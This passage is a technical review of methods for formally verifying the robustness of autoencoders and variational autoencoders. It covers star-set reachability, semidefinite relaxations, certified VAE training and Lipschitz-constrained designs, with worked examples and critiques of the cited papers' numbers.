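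The only type of fault considered is a brief, high spike, which a voltage surge in the sensor can cause. Each test signal has one spike added at a random time. For the proof, the user specifies where the spike occurs and how far it can move the reading.

Pal and Johnson propose two measures of robustness. Let n be the number of readings, b the allowed deviation from x*, and lowᵢ and highᵢ the lowest and highest values of output reading i in the reachable set.

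- **Percentage robustness** is 100/n times the number of readings i for which lowᵢ ≥ x*ᵢ − b and highᵢ ≤ x*ᵢ + b.
- **Un-robustness grade** is the largest value of x*ᵢ − lowᵢ or highᵢ − x*ᵢ over all readings, divided by b.

Percentage robustness is 100 exactly when the grade is at most 1.

The paper works through one example with two bands. When b is 0.0389, all 100 readings stay within the band. When b is 0.0233, only 95 do, so percentage robustness is 95. The largest deviation is at reading 96, where the output can fall to 0.6695, and the grade is 1.5536.

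The paper appears to mislabel one of the numbers in this calculation. It gives 0.7057 as the lower limit of the band at reading 96 and measures the deviation from there, although it defines deviation as the distance from the undisturbed signal. If 0.7057 were the lower limit, the signal would be at 0.7290 and the output could deviate from it by 0.0595, which would put the output outside the wider band as well. The numbers agree if 0.7057 is the undisturbed signal. The deviation is then 0.0362, which is within the wider band but outside the narrower one.

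Percentage robustness can be misleading on its own. A network that copied its input would reproduce 99 of the 100 readings perfectly and pass on the whole spike, so its percentage robustness would be 99, higher than the autoencoder's 95. The problem would show in its grade, which would equal the height of the spike divided by b. An engineer can also multiply the grade by b to find how wide the band would have to be for the proof to succeed, which is 0.0362 in the example.

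The paper is a work in progress, and its single example shows only that the method runs on an autoencoder. Pal and Johnson set out to find how large a fault the controller can tolerate, but they don't report a largest tolerable spike. They also give no totals for the 363 test signals and no running times.

The 2020 SMT work came first, but Pal and Johnson's narrower claim to be the first to apply reachability analysis to autoencoders may still be right.

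### From one spike to many

A single spike is an easy case for the exact method because the input set is a line segment. The network divides the segment into consecutive intervals and is affine on each one. The exact method therefore produces one star per interval, usually far fewer than 2ᴺ in total.

Tran, Bak and colleagues used equally simple input sets to analyse VGG19, a large image classifier. They applied an attack to a photograph of a bell pepper and varied only the attack's strength, by at most two ten-millionths of its full size. At 98 percent strength, the exact method found an image that the network misclassified as a strawberry, while the approximate method returned "unknown". Both methods took about a minute on the narrower of two ranges. But on the wider range at 50 percent strength, the exact method took 1,770 seconds and the approximate one 197, so even a one-variable input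 set can cross many affine pieces.

Covering every possible position of one spike in a 100-reading signal takes 100 separate runs. Two simultaneous spikes can occur at 4,950 pairs of positions, and each pair needs an input set with two variables. If every reading can be wrong at once, one run is enough, but its input set has 100 variables.

*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) examines input faults in networks that estimate a battery's charge or a turbine's remaining life. These networks also turn time series into numbers, though they are not autoencoders. The faults affect one sensor or all of them, at one moment or throughout the signal.

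The 2023 paper adds a third measure, percentage overlap robustness. It is the percentage of the output range that lies inside the allowed band at each moment, averaged over all moments. If the output can lie between 0.70 and 0.80 and the band runs from 0.72 to at least 0.80, the overlap is 80 percent.

This measure gives partial credit to outputs that are only slightly outside the band, but it is not a guarantee when computed with an approximate method. Suppose the true outputs lie between 0.95 and 1.00 and the band ends at 0.90. If the approximate range is 0.85 to 1.05, the measured overlap is 25 percent, although every true output is outside the band. Percentage robustness does not have this problem, because a loose approximation can lower it but never raise it.

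### NNV in 2026

NNV has since expanded to handle video, graph-structured data and small errors in a network's weights. Autoencoders have received less attention. Tumlin and colleagues list autoencoders and transformers among the models to which they plan to extend star sets. Pal and Johnson had already analysed a small autoencoder with NNV, so the plan is probably to support autoencoders more generally.

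In the 2026 verification competition, NNV placed fifth of 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on graphics processors and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. Its main advantage over NNV is speed, because NNV's star methods solve many linear programs, though this extra work can make the bounds tighter. In 2020, Tran, Bak and colleagues compared approximate stars with their own version of DeepPoly, an earlier method that bounds each ReLU with only one upper and one lower line. On a medium-sized digit classifier under their strongest attack, approximate stars proved robustness for 88 of 100 images and DeepPoly for 38.

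For networks that are too large for any of these methods, NNV now offers a probabilistic mode. It samples inputs, trains a simpler model to imitate the network, and uses a separate set of samples to estimate how far the simpler model's outputs can be from the network's. Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 of these samples for each property of an object detector. This gives at least 99.9 percent confidence that a new input drawn from the same distribution has at least a 99.9 percent chance of producing an output inside the computed set. But the set may miss some outputs, so a deliberately chosen fault could violate a property that the tool reports as holding.

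### Autoencoder models of dynamical systems

For an autoencoder that predicts how a physical system will behave, the relevant error is the distance between the predicted and the true output. Bounding the two outputs separately again loses precision, because the verifier might compare the prediction for one input sequence with the true output for another. The mixed-integer method by Ledda and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this by putting the network and the system's equations into one optimisation problem with shared inputs.

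The problems were quick to solve:

| System | Solving time |
|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.26 s |
| Vehicle with three gears | 0.90 s |
| Two water tanks | 4.14 s |

The networks have only 36 ReLUs, but modeling the vehicle adds another 300 binary variables, one for each gear at each of the 100 time steps. Each additional time step or neuron adds a fixed number of variables and constraints, but the solving time can grow exponentially in the worst case.

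The search always starts from the system's zero state, so it would miss any larger errors that arise from other starting states. For the water tanks, Ledda and colleagues say they found only a lower bound on the worst case, because the equations make the problem nonconvex and the solver may have missed a worse input.

In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) aim to prove that a system whose equations are unknown will reach a goal while avoiding unsafe regions. Standard methods divide the space of possible states into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Reed and colleagues instead divide the latent space of an autoencoder, which has fewer dimensions. Their largest example is a 26-dimensional system that a neural network controls.

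A proof about latent codes applies to the real system only if the encoder preserves the relevant regions. Reed and colleagues therefore restrict the encoder's design, for example by requiring strictly increasing activation functions. With these restrictions, when the encoder maps a convex region, every point on the boundary of the result comes from a point on the original boundary. They can then enclose the encoded region by sampling the original boundary, without running a neural network verifier.

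States with the same latent code can evolve differently, so the model of the latent dynamics predicts a set of possible next codes. Reed and colleagues learn this model from examples, with error bounds that assume a known limit on how irregular the dynamics can be. If every path from a latent cell reaches the goal safely, the system also reaches the goal safely from every real state that the encoder maps to that cell. The decoder helps train the encoder, but the proof does not use it, so the guarantee holds even if the reconstructions are poor.

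## Semidefinite bounds for a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits

In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues bounded the reconstruction error of the decoder in a variational autoencoder (VAE). Unlike Reed and colleagues, they left out the encoder. They had built their solver for image classifiers trained without regard to verification, and they used the VAE to test whether it also worked on a different kind of property.

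### What the proof covers

A VAE's encoder returns a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each latent coordinate j, instead of a single latent code. The VAE then samples the code from the Gaussian distribution with those parameters. The decoder D is deterministic. During training it receives many codes for the same image, so it learns to give similar outputs for all codes near the mean.

Since an extreme draw can always produce a bad output, Dathathri and colleagues replaced the random draw with a box. For a test image x, they require

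‖x − D(z)‖₂² ≤ t for every z with |zⱼ − μⱼ| ≤ ασⱼ in every coordinate j.

The encoder runs once on a fixed image x to give the centre and widths of the box. For every code z in the box, the squared L2 distance between x and the decoder's output must be at most the error threshold t, so the requirement involves no randomness. The proof does not cover small changes to the image, which could change the means and so move the box.

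The threshold t (τ in the paper) was 40.97, the median squared distance from an image in the MNIST set of handwritten digits to the nearest image with a different label. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, this allows an error of about 0.23 per pixel. The threshold is lenient because, for half of the images, an image of a different digit lies within it, so a reconstruction could meet it and still show the wrong digit.

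### Why squared error is awkward for linear solvers

A linear program cannot maximise the squared L2 error directly, because that error is a sum of 784 squares, one for each pixel. Unlike an L∞ limit, a squared L2 limit cannot be checked one pixel at a time, because a large error in one pixel is acceptable if the errors in the others are small. Maximising a sum of squares is hard even on a single affine piece, since many corners of the piece can be local maxima.

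Linear methods get around this by bounding each pixel separately. The baseline in the 2020 experiment did so with interval arithmetic. If output pixel i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, its distance from xᵢ is at most the larger of |uᵢ − xᵢ| and |xᵢ − lᵢ|. Squaring these maximum distances and adding them gives an upper bound on the squared error. This bound is loose because the intervals are too wide and because the pixels need not all reach their largest errors at the same code.

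A decoder with one ReLU shows both effects. Let the code be a single number s between −1 and 1, let h = max(0, s), and let the output be (h, h − s). The image to reconstruct is (0, 0). For positive s the output is (s, 0), and for negative s it is (0, −s), so the squared error is s², which is at most 1. Interval arithmetic puts h between 0 and 1 and h − s between −1 and 2, which gives a bound of 1 + 4 = 5. Even the exact range of each output, 0 to 1, gives a bound of 2, although the two outputs are never both 1.

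### From a ReLU to a semidefinite program

Three conditions describe a ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ s,  h(h − s) = 0.

The first two conditions require h to be at least 0 and at least s, and the third forces it to equal one of them. A range l ≤ h ≤ u can also be written as the quadratic condition (h − l)(h − u) ≤ 0. The network, the box and the squared error then all use products of at most two variables. Nothing has been relaxed yet, so this problem is as hard as the original.

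The relaxation starts from a table of all products of 1, s and h:

| | 1 | s | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | s | h |
| s | s | s² | sh |
| h | h | sh | h² |

Replacing s², sh and h² with new variables p, q and r makes every quadratic condition linear. For example, h(h − s) = 0 becomes r = q. For the problem to stay exact, the table must have rank one, meaning that its entries are the pairwise products of a single list of numbers. Dropping this rank condition makes the problem tractable, as *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes.

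The remaining, weaker condition is that the table X is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every list v of three numbers. A table of true products satisfies it because vᵀXv is then the square of v₁ + v₂s + v₃h. The condition also restricts the new variables, for instance by implying that r ≥ h² and q² ≤ pr. The resulting problem is a semidefinite program (SDP), which is convex, so every local maximum is also a global one.

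For the one-ReLU decoder, the squared error h² + (h − s)² becomes 2r − 2q + p. Since r = q, this equals p, and the range of s gives p ≤ 1. The relaxation therefore gives the exact answer, 1, whereas intervals gave 5.

For a whole network, the table has a row and a column for every activation, so it can capture relationships between neurons that a separate triangle around each ReLU misses. The bound is usually no longer exact, because the best table may not correspond to any code.

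### Why every choice of weights gives a bound

Dathathri and colleagues solve the dual of this problem. They give each constraint a nonnegative weight, multiply it by the constraint's slack, and add the results to the squared error to get the Lagrangian. Any code in the box satisfies all the constraints, so the added terms are never negative and the Lagrangian is at least as large as the squared error. Its maximum is therefore an upper bound on the error for any choice of weights.

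In the one-ReLU example, two constraints are enough, h(h − s) ≤ 0 and s² ≤ 1. With weights λ₁ and λ₂, the Lagrangian is

h² + (h − s)² − λ₁h(h − s) + λ₂(1 − s²).

With λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1.5, it simplifies to 1.5 − 2(h − s/2)², which proves that the error never exceeds 1.5. With λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, everything cancels except the constant 1, which is the exact maximum. The dual problem is to find the weights that give the lowest bound. If the optimiser stops early, the bound is looser but still valid. Stopping early while maximising over tables would be unsafe, because the value reached could be below the true worst case.

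In a large network, finding the maximum of the Lagrangian is itself difficult, so the method bounds it using an eigenvalue. After rescaling every activation to lie between −1 and 1, the Lagrangian has the form

c + ½vᵀMv,

where v lists the number 1 and all N activations, and the constant c and the matrix M depend on the weights. Take any numbers κ₀, …, κ_N that are at least zero, and let K be the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If K − M is positive semidefinite, then vᵀMv is at most the sum of κᵢvᵢ², which is at most the sum of the κᵢ, so the error is at most c plus half that sum. If K − M has a smallest eigenvalue of −m, below zero, adding m to every κᵢ repairs it and raises the bound by (N + 1)m/2. Any starting point therefore leads to a valid bound at the cost of one eigenvalue computation.

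### Working without the full matrix

Standard interior-point solvers for SDPs need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of activations. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 activations, roughly the size of their VAE decoder, would need about 10 petabytes.

Their own solver needs only the smallest eigenvalue of K − M and its eigenvector. The Lanczos algorithm can estimate both from matrix-vector products, and automatic differentiation computes each product with about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass through the network. The optimiser uses the eigenvector to compute how the bound changes with each weight, adjusts the weights slightly, and sets any negative ones to zero. It never builds the full matrix, so its memory use grows only linearly with the number of activations.

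The Lanczos algorithm can overestimate the smallest eigenvalue, which would make the bound too low. Dathathri and colleagues therefore computed the eigenvalues for the final result with a standard non-iterative routine. This took about two hours on the VAE, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos estimate. The routine also needs the full matrix, which has about 100 million entries for this decoder. They warn that even one such computation may be infeasible for larger models.

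### Results on 100 digit images

The encoder had three fully connected layers of 512 neurons and a final layer with 16 outputs. The decoder had a fully connected layer of 1,568 neurons followed by two transposed convolutions, which decoders often use to enlarge images. For a range of values of α, Dathathri and colleagues measured the share of 100 samples for which they could prove that the error stayed within the threshold.

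Interval arithmetic proved half of the cases at α of about 0.01. The semidefinite method proved half at about 0.5, where the box is 50 times as wide in every coordinate. A gradient-based attack also searched each box for a code with too large an error. Up to α = 0.1, the share of cases proved was close to the share that survived the attack, so few were left undecided.

The factor of 50 is an improvement over the loosest common method. Dathathri and colleagues ran a linear relaxation on their classifiers but not on the VAE, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain requires an SDP.

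Even the wider boxes contain very few of the codes the VAE would draw. If the encoder's 16 outputs are eight means and eight standard deviations, a random code falls inside the box for α = 0.5 only about once in 2,200 draws, because all eight coordinates must be within half a standard deviation of their means. A box that contains 95 percent of the draws would need an α of about 2.7. The experiment shows that the decoder is stable close to the mean code, but it doesn't bound the error of a typical random reconstruction.

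Each proof took under seven hours on one P100 graphics processor. At seven hours per proof, testing 100 images at one value of α would take 700 processor-hours.

The method is sound but incomplete. A proof can fail even when the property holds, because the relaxation is too loose or the optimiser stopped too soon. The solver returns weights rather than a code, so a failed proof provides no counterexample, and only the separate attack can supply one.

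Tests on a small classifier suggest that the relaxation usually loosens the bound more than stopping the solver early does. On ten images, early stopping loosened the bound on the classification score by an average of 0.10, while the gap between the exact SDP value and the best attack averaged 0.80. The relaxation also depends on the range given to the solver for each activation. On the same classifier, replacing interval ranges with tighter ones from linear bounds raised the share of images proved robust from 83.0 to 91.2 percent, close to the 93.4 percent on which attacks failed. The VAE experiment used interval ranges, so tighter ones could probably improve its results too.

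### Faster semidefinite methods

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that full SDP solvers, including the one from 2020, still require too much computation above about 10,000 neurons. Recent work instead uses semidefinite reasoning to improve the linear bounds that faster verifiers pass from layer to layer. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) introduced this approach for L2 balls of inputs. It encloses the possible values at each layer in a simple ellipsoid, which can be much too large when the layer's weights stretch the set in some directions and squeeze it in others.

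Chiu and colleagues keep the stretched shape. This would normally require a large semidefinite condition at every layer, so they replace it with a stricter condition that is quick to check. After rescaling, each diagonal entry of a matrix must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. On a classifier for small colour photographs, their method proved robustness for 39.5 percent of the images, taking an average of 25 seconds each. *SDP-CROWN* proved it for 9 percent, and α-CROWN, which uses only linear bounds, for 0.5 percent. At most 63.5 percent were provable, because attacks succeeded on the rest.

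Chiu and colleagues tested the method only on classifiers, but it could suit a VAE decoder because it also accepts boxes with a different width in each coordinate. It bounds linear functions of the output, such as the difference between two class scores. Bounding a squared reconstruction error would need a further step, such as adding a layer that squares each pixel's error and using linear bounds on the squares.

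*(DNN)^2* (2026) tightens the SDP itself by requiring its matrices to have no negative entries as well as being positive semidefinite. To save memory, the solver stores each matrix as a product of smaller factors. The 2020 experiment still appears to be the main semidefinite result for the squared error of a VAE not trained for verification.

### Bounding the random code as well

Training has brought a larger change. In *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) bound the error of a whole VAE, including the encoder and the random draw. Their training method, CIVET, uses a bound that covers every image within L∞ distance ε of a test image but may fail for a small share of the draws, 5 percent in their experiments.

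The calculation has three steps:

1. Interval arithmetic on the encoder gives a range for each mean and each standard deviation.
2. These ranges determine a box in the latent space that contains the code with at least 95 percent probability, whichever image in the ball the encoder receives.
3. Interval arithmetic on the decoder bounds the error over that box.

With 32 latent coordinates, the box must extend about 3.2 standard deviations on either side of the mean, even if the encoder's outputs don't vary. Interval arithmetic would normally be far too loose on a box this large, but CIVET trains the network to make the resulting bound small.

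Xu and colleagues tested it on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The table gives average mean squared errors. The attack column shows the larger of the averages for two attacks.

| Data and radius ε | Training | Undisturbed | Under attack | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
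| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0922 | 0.1884 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0261 | 0.0274 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0216 | 0.0340 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

The threshold in the 2020 experiment corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.052. CIVET's average bound on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 is about a sixth of that, although it covers disturbed images and nearly all random codes. Errors under attack also fell sharply, so the training made the networks both more stable and easier to verify. However, errors on undisturbed images rose by between 17 and 51 percent, and training for the largest CIFAR-10 radius took 296 minutes instead of 45.

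Xu and colleagues computed the final bounds with a verifier based on *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021), which generalises the dual method to random quantities. This method replaces the fixed weight on each constraint with a function of a layer's activations. The bounds would be exact with the best functions, but practical versions use simpler ones.

Users who can retrain their VAE no longer need an SDP to get a useful bound. Those who must verify an existing network are worse off, as the rows for standard training show. Le and colleagues had the same difficulty with their radio image decoder. They bounded the mean absolute error, which suits linear methods better than squared error does, but before retraining, the bound for their large decoder exceeded 1 at every noise level. Such a bound is useless because pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

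### Decoders as descriptions of possible images

Other recent work uses a decoder to define the inputs over which another network is verified. A norm ball around an image is a poor description of a lighting change, which alters thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. A small movement in latent space may describe it well. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) connects a VAE's decoder to a vehicle controller and verifies the combined network over polytopes in the latent space, so the verifier searches only a few latent dimensions instead of every pixel.

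*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) looks for boxes of latent codes that all decode to outputs with a required property. A gradient search finds a candidate box, and the program enlarges it as long as a verifier can prove the property for every code in it.

These proofs cover only images that the decoder can produce. They do not cover a camera image that the VAE reconstructs poorly, and the controller may react differently to that image than to its reconstruction. A bound on the reconstruction error would limit how much the two images can differ, but the controller would also have to be robust to a difference of that size.

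## Autoencoders built to have a known maximum sensitivity

A verifier takes a finished network and works out what it can do in one region of inputs. Some designers instead choose a limit on the network's sensitivity before training and build every layer to respect it. The limit is a Lipschitz constant, a number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

If an autoencoder has a maximum sensitivity of L, its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Once the designer knows L, a proof takes some arithmetic and at most one run of the network, and doesn't need a solver.

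### What follows from L

If x is closer to x* than δ/L, then f(x) is closer to f(x*) than δ. This gives a lower bound on the robustness radius:

rob_δ(f, x*) ≥ δ/L.

An upper bound on the worst-case error follows from the same triangle inequality as for ε-δ robustness, with Lε in place of δ. On a ball of radius ε around x*, the error is at most

‖x* − f(x*)‖ + (1 + L)ε.

By the same argument, the reconstruction error at every point in the ball is at least ‖x* − f(x*)‖ − (1 + L)ε. This lower bound is the relevant one around a known anomaly.

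The simplest way to get L is to multiply the layers' constants. Under the L∞ norm, the constant of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any of its rows. A ReLU has a constant of 1.

For the one-ReLU network with h = max(0, 2x₁ − 0.5x₂) and output (h, 0), this gives L = 2.5. With δ = 0.2, the radius is at least 0.2/2.5 = 0.08. This bound is exact at the reference input (0.5, 0) because the ReLU is active there. At (−0.5, 0), the weighted sum is −1, so the input has to move by 0.48 before the output can reach 0.2. The formula still gives 0.08 because L is the network's maximum sensitivity over all inputs and does not depend on x*.

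For the network with h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and output (2h, −2h), each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so L = 4. The error at the origin is zero, so the bound on the ball of radius 1 is (1 + 4) × 1 = 5, while the true worst-case error is 3. The bound is loose because it allows the input and output to move in opposite directions. At the worst input, (1, −1), they move in the same direction, with the first input coordinate rising by 1 and the first output coordinate by 4. The difference x − f(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 3, which would give the exact worst-case error, but multiplying the layers' constants does not produce this value.

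The product can also be far higher than the network's own constant, L. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their constants is 100, but together they return the input unchanged, so L is 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ten years of work on such networks, describes the product as typically much too pessimistic for a network trained in the ordinary way. The product becomes useful when the designer controls every layer's constant.

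### How small L can be

Proving denoising requires a radius larger than the tolerance δ, and δ/L is larger than δ only if L is below 1. A network with L below 1 cannot reconstruct well everywhere. If two inputs are a distance D apart, their outputs are at most LD apart, so by the triangle inequality their reconstruction errors add up to at least (1 − L)D. For example, if L = 0.5 and the inputs are 1 apart, at least one of them has an error of 0.25 or more.

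Böing's denoising proof for sine curves avoided this conflict because it covered a single ball. A global Lipschitz constant applies to every pair of inputs, including pairs that the autoencoder has to keep apart.

The conflict disappears at L = 1. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects each input onto a flat subspace, which never increases L2 distances, so it is an autoencoder with an L2 constant of 1. A nonlinear autoencoder with a larger constant is worth using only if it gives better reconstructions or more useful codes than PCA does.

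### Keeping each layer within its limit

Most of these designs use the L2 norm. The L2 constant of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by this number, so the layer's constant becomes 1.

The usual way to find the largest singular value is the power method, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, starting from equal coordinates, the first three estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00, which approach the true value of 2 from below. Dividing the matrix by the first estimate would leave the layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1.26, which invalidates a proof that relies on a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues warn about this error and point to Gram iteration, which approaches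 the value from above.

*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* uses another method, Björck orthonormalisation, which pushes all singular values of a matrix W towards 1 by repeating the step

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Any value that starts at 2 or below has a magnitude of at most 1 after one step, so the program can stop early without a layer's constant exceeding 1. To give a three-layer network a constant of 5, the program then multiplies each layer by the cube root of 5, about 1.71.

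The ReLU activation function replaces negative numbers with zero, which can bring two different inputs closer together, and later layers with limited sensitivity may be unable to separate them again. Many Lipschitz networks instead use GroupSort, which sorts the neurons' values within small groups, so it keeps every value and never increases distances.

An L2 guarantee becomes weaker when restated for the L∞ norm. An L∞ ball of radius ε in n dimensions contains points at an L2 distance of ε√n from its centre. For a 784-pixel image, the L∞ radius derived from an L2 constant is therefore 28 times smaller than the L2 radius.

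### Variational autoencoders with a guaranteed radius

A VAE draws its latent code at random, so the same image can give different reconstructions. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* therefore defines robustness with a probability. A VAE is robust to a disturbance of an input x* if, with probability greater than p, its reconstructions of the disturbed and undisturbed input are within L2 distance δ of each other. (The paper writes r for δ and ε for p.) The robustness radius is the largest value R such that the VAE is robust to every disturbance with L2 norm below R.

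The bound on the radius uses three Lipschitz constants: L_D for the decoder, L_μ for the encoder's mean and L_σ for its standard deviation. For a disturbance of size d, the derivation has three steps:

1. The reconstructions are within δ of each other if the two codes are within δ/L_D.
2. The average squared distance between the codes is the squared distance between their means plus the sum of their variances. The first part is at most (L_μd)². The second is at most (L_σd + 2s)², where s is the L2 norm of the standard deviations at x*.
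3. Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average. The probability that the codes are too far apart is at most the average squared distance divided by (δ/L_D)².

Setting this probability to 1 − p and solving for d gives the radius. The formula is simplest when the standard deviations are fixed numbers that don't depend on the input, because L_σ is then zero:

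radius ≥ √( (1 − p)(δ/L_D)² − 4s² ) / L_μ.

Halving L_μ doubles this bound. Lowering L_D also raises it, partly by reducing the effect of the random noise, which uses up some of the tolerance even when the input is undisturbed. If the noise uses up all of the tolerance, the number under the root is negative and there is no guarantee. Without noise, and with p = 0, the formula reduces to δ/(L_D L_μ), the same rule as for an ordinary autoencoder. The 4 is larger than necessary when the standard deviations are fixed, because the variances then add up to exactly 2s².

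The formula for fixed standard deviations doesn't depend on the input, so it gives one radius for all inputs, which the designer can calculate before training. For a VAE whose standard deviations vary, the paper derives a separate radius for each input. The printed formula for that radius has 4s where its proof has 4s², so the result is too low when s is below 1 and too high when s is above 1.

Markov's inequality gives a weak bound when p is close to 1. A second bound uses the tail of the chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squared Gaussian draws. The method takes the larger of the two radii.

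The experiments used images of handwritten digits and clothing, with ten latent coordinates and three fully connected layers in each network. The tolerance was δ = 8 and the probability p = 0.5. With s = 0.1, a value from one of the experiments, the two bounds give these radii when the encoder mean and the decoder have the same constant:

| L_D and L_μ | Radius for p = 0.5 | Radius for p = 0.99 |
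|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.05 | none |

These radii are small. A disturbance with an L2 norm of 0.22, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by 0.008. The tolerance of 8 is generous, since the limit of 6.4 on the L2 error in the previous section's semidefinite experiment was already lenient. At p = 0.5, the reconstruction may also exceed the tolerance on almost half of the draws.

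Part of the looseness seems avoidable. The decoder ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The paper uses a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the sigmoid, but its steepest slope is only ¼. If the rest of the decoder has a constant of 5, the whole decoder has a constant of at most 1.25, and the radius for p = 0.5 rises from 0.22 to 1.14.

The experiments compared the proven bounds with radii estimated by starting from a large radius and lowering it until repeated attacks failed. All the estimates were above the bounds, often by a wide margin. A valid bound can't exceed the true radius, and attacks tend to overestimate it, so this result is more a check for mistakes than a measure of how tight the bounds are. The comparison with ordinary VAEs is more informative. At every Lipschitz constant tested, the Lipschitz VAEs had larger estimated radii on average, and the radii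 grew as the constant fell.

Reconstruction quality fell as robustness rose. The paper puts the useful range of constants at about 5 to 10. Below 5 the reconstructions were too poor, and above 10 the networks were about as easy to attack as ordinary VAEs.

The constraint also spread out the codes in the latent space, because a decoder with a constant of 5 can produce two images 8 apart only if their codes are at least 1.6 apart. This is a problem for generating new images, because the usual method draws codes from a standard Gaussian, and few training images now have codes there. Increasing the weight of the training term that keeps codes close to that Gaussian reduced the spread.

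### A detector with a minimum error outside its intervals

An anomaly detector needs large reconstruction errors on anomalies, and a small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee them. For example, the identity network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and reconstructs every input without error. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (Diop and Plantevit, 2026) combines a Lipschitz decoder with an encoder that gives nearly the same code to all inputs far outside the normal range.

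The DiffInt detector works on tables of numbers, with each feature scaled from −1 to 1. Its latent code has 200 units, and each unit has a learned interval for every feature. A unit's membership for a feature is close to 1 inside the interval and falls smoothly to zero outside it. DiffInt multiplies each unit's memberships over all features, then divides each product by the sum of the products for all units, so the entries of the code add up to 1. The decoder reconstructs the record from this code, and the anomaly score is the mean absolute error of the reconstruction.

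The division causes the collapse. Well above an interval's upper end u, the membership of a value x is approximately

e^(−(x − u)/T) = e^(−x/T) · e^(u/T),

where T, set to 0.1, controls how gradually the interval ends. The factor e^(−x/T) is the same for every unit, so it cancels in the division. What remains depends on the upper ends of the intervals and no longer on x.

Suppose there is one feature and two units, with intervals [−0.5, 0.2] and [−0.5, 0.3]. At x = 0.8 the code is (0.270, 0.730), and at x = 1 it is (0.269, 0.731). The codes are almost the same, so if the decoder returns 0.1 for the first input, it returns nearly 0.1 for the second. The errors are then about 0.7 and 0.9, increasing as the input moves further from the normal range.

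The last step needs a Lipschitz decoder, because an unconstrained one could turn a tiny difference between codes into a large difference between outputs. Let c₀ be the code to which distant inputs collapse, g(c₀) the decoder's output for it, and κ the largest L2 distance between c₀ and the code of such an input. For a record with N features,

mean absolute error ≥ ‖x − g(c₀)‖₁/N − L_Dκ/√N.

The first term is the average distance per feature between the record and one fixed point. The second allows for the small remaining differences between codes.

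Diop and Plantevit tested this inequality with a spectrally normalised decoder on six datasets. It held for every test record outside the learned intervals, with no violations. The price was a lower AUC:

| Dataset | AUC, ordinary decoder | AUC, Lipschitz decoder | L_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 0.891 | 0.744 | 1.05 |
| wbc | 0.930 | 0.903 | 1.03 |
| ionosphere | 0.953 | 0.828 | 1.04 |
| pima | 0.696 | 0.686 | 1.04 |
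| cardio | 0.976 | 0.955 | 1.06 |
| satimage-2 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 1.07 |
| Mean | 0.908 | 0.851 | 1.05 |

The detector's main results come from the ordinary decoder, which has no certificate, and Diop and Plantevit state that the guarantee does not apply to them. With this decoder, DiffInt had the best average rank among 23 methods on 48 datasets, although the difference from the next six was not statistically significant.

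Even with the Lipschitz decoder, the theorem covers few realistic anomalies. It applies only to records that lie beyond the intervals of all units in every feature that the intervals meaningfully restrict. Diop and Plantevit found that a version of this condition held for 100 percent of test anomalies on glass (which has only nine anomalies in total), 10 percent on ionosphere and none on cardio. Most anomalies have a few abnormal features and many normal ones. For these, the encoder reduces the weight of the units whose intervals the record violates, but the theorem gives no minimum error. Tests found no violations on such records, but the theorem does not rule them out.

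The theorem also does not provide a numerical certificate, because it gives κ only up to an unstated constant and its proof treats the contribution of the unrestricted features as zero when it is only approximately zero.

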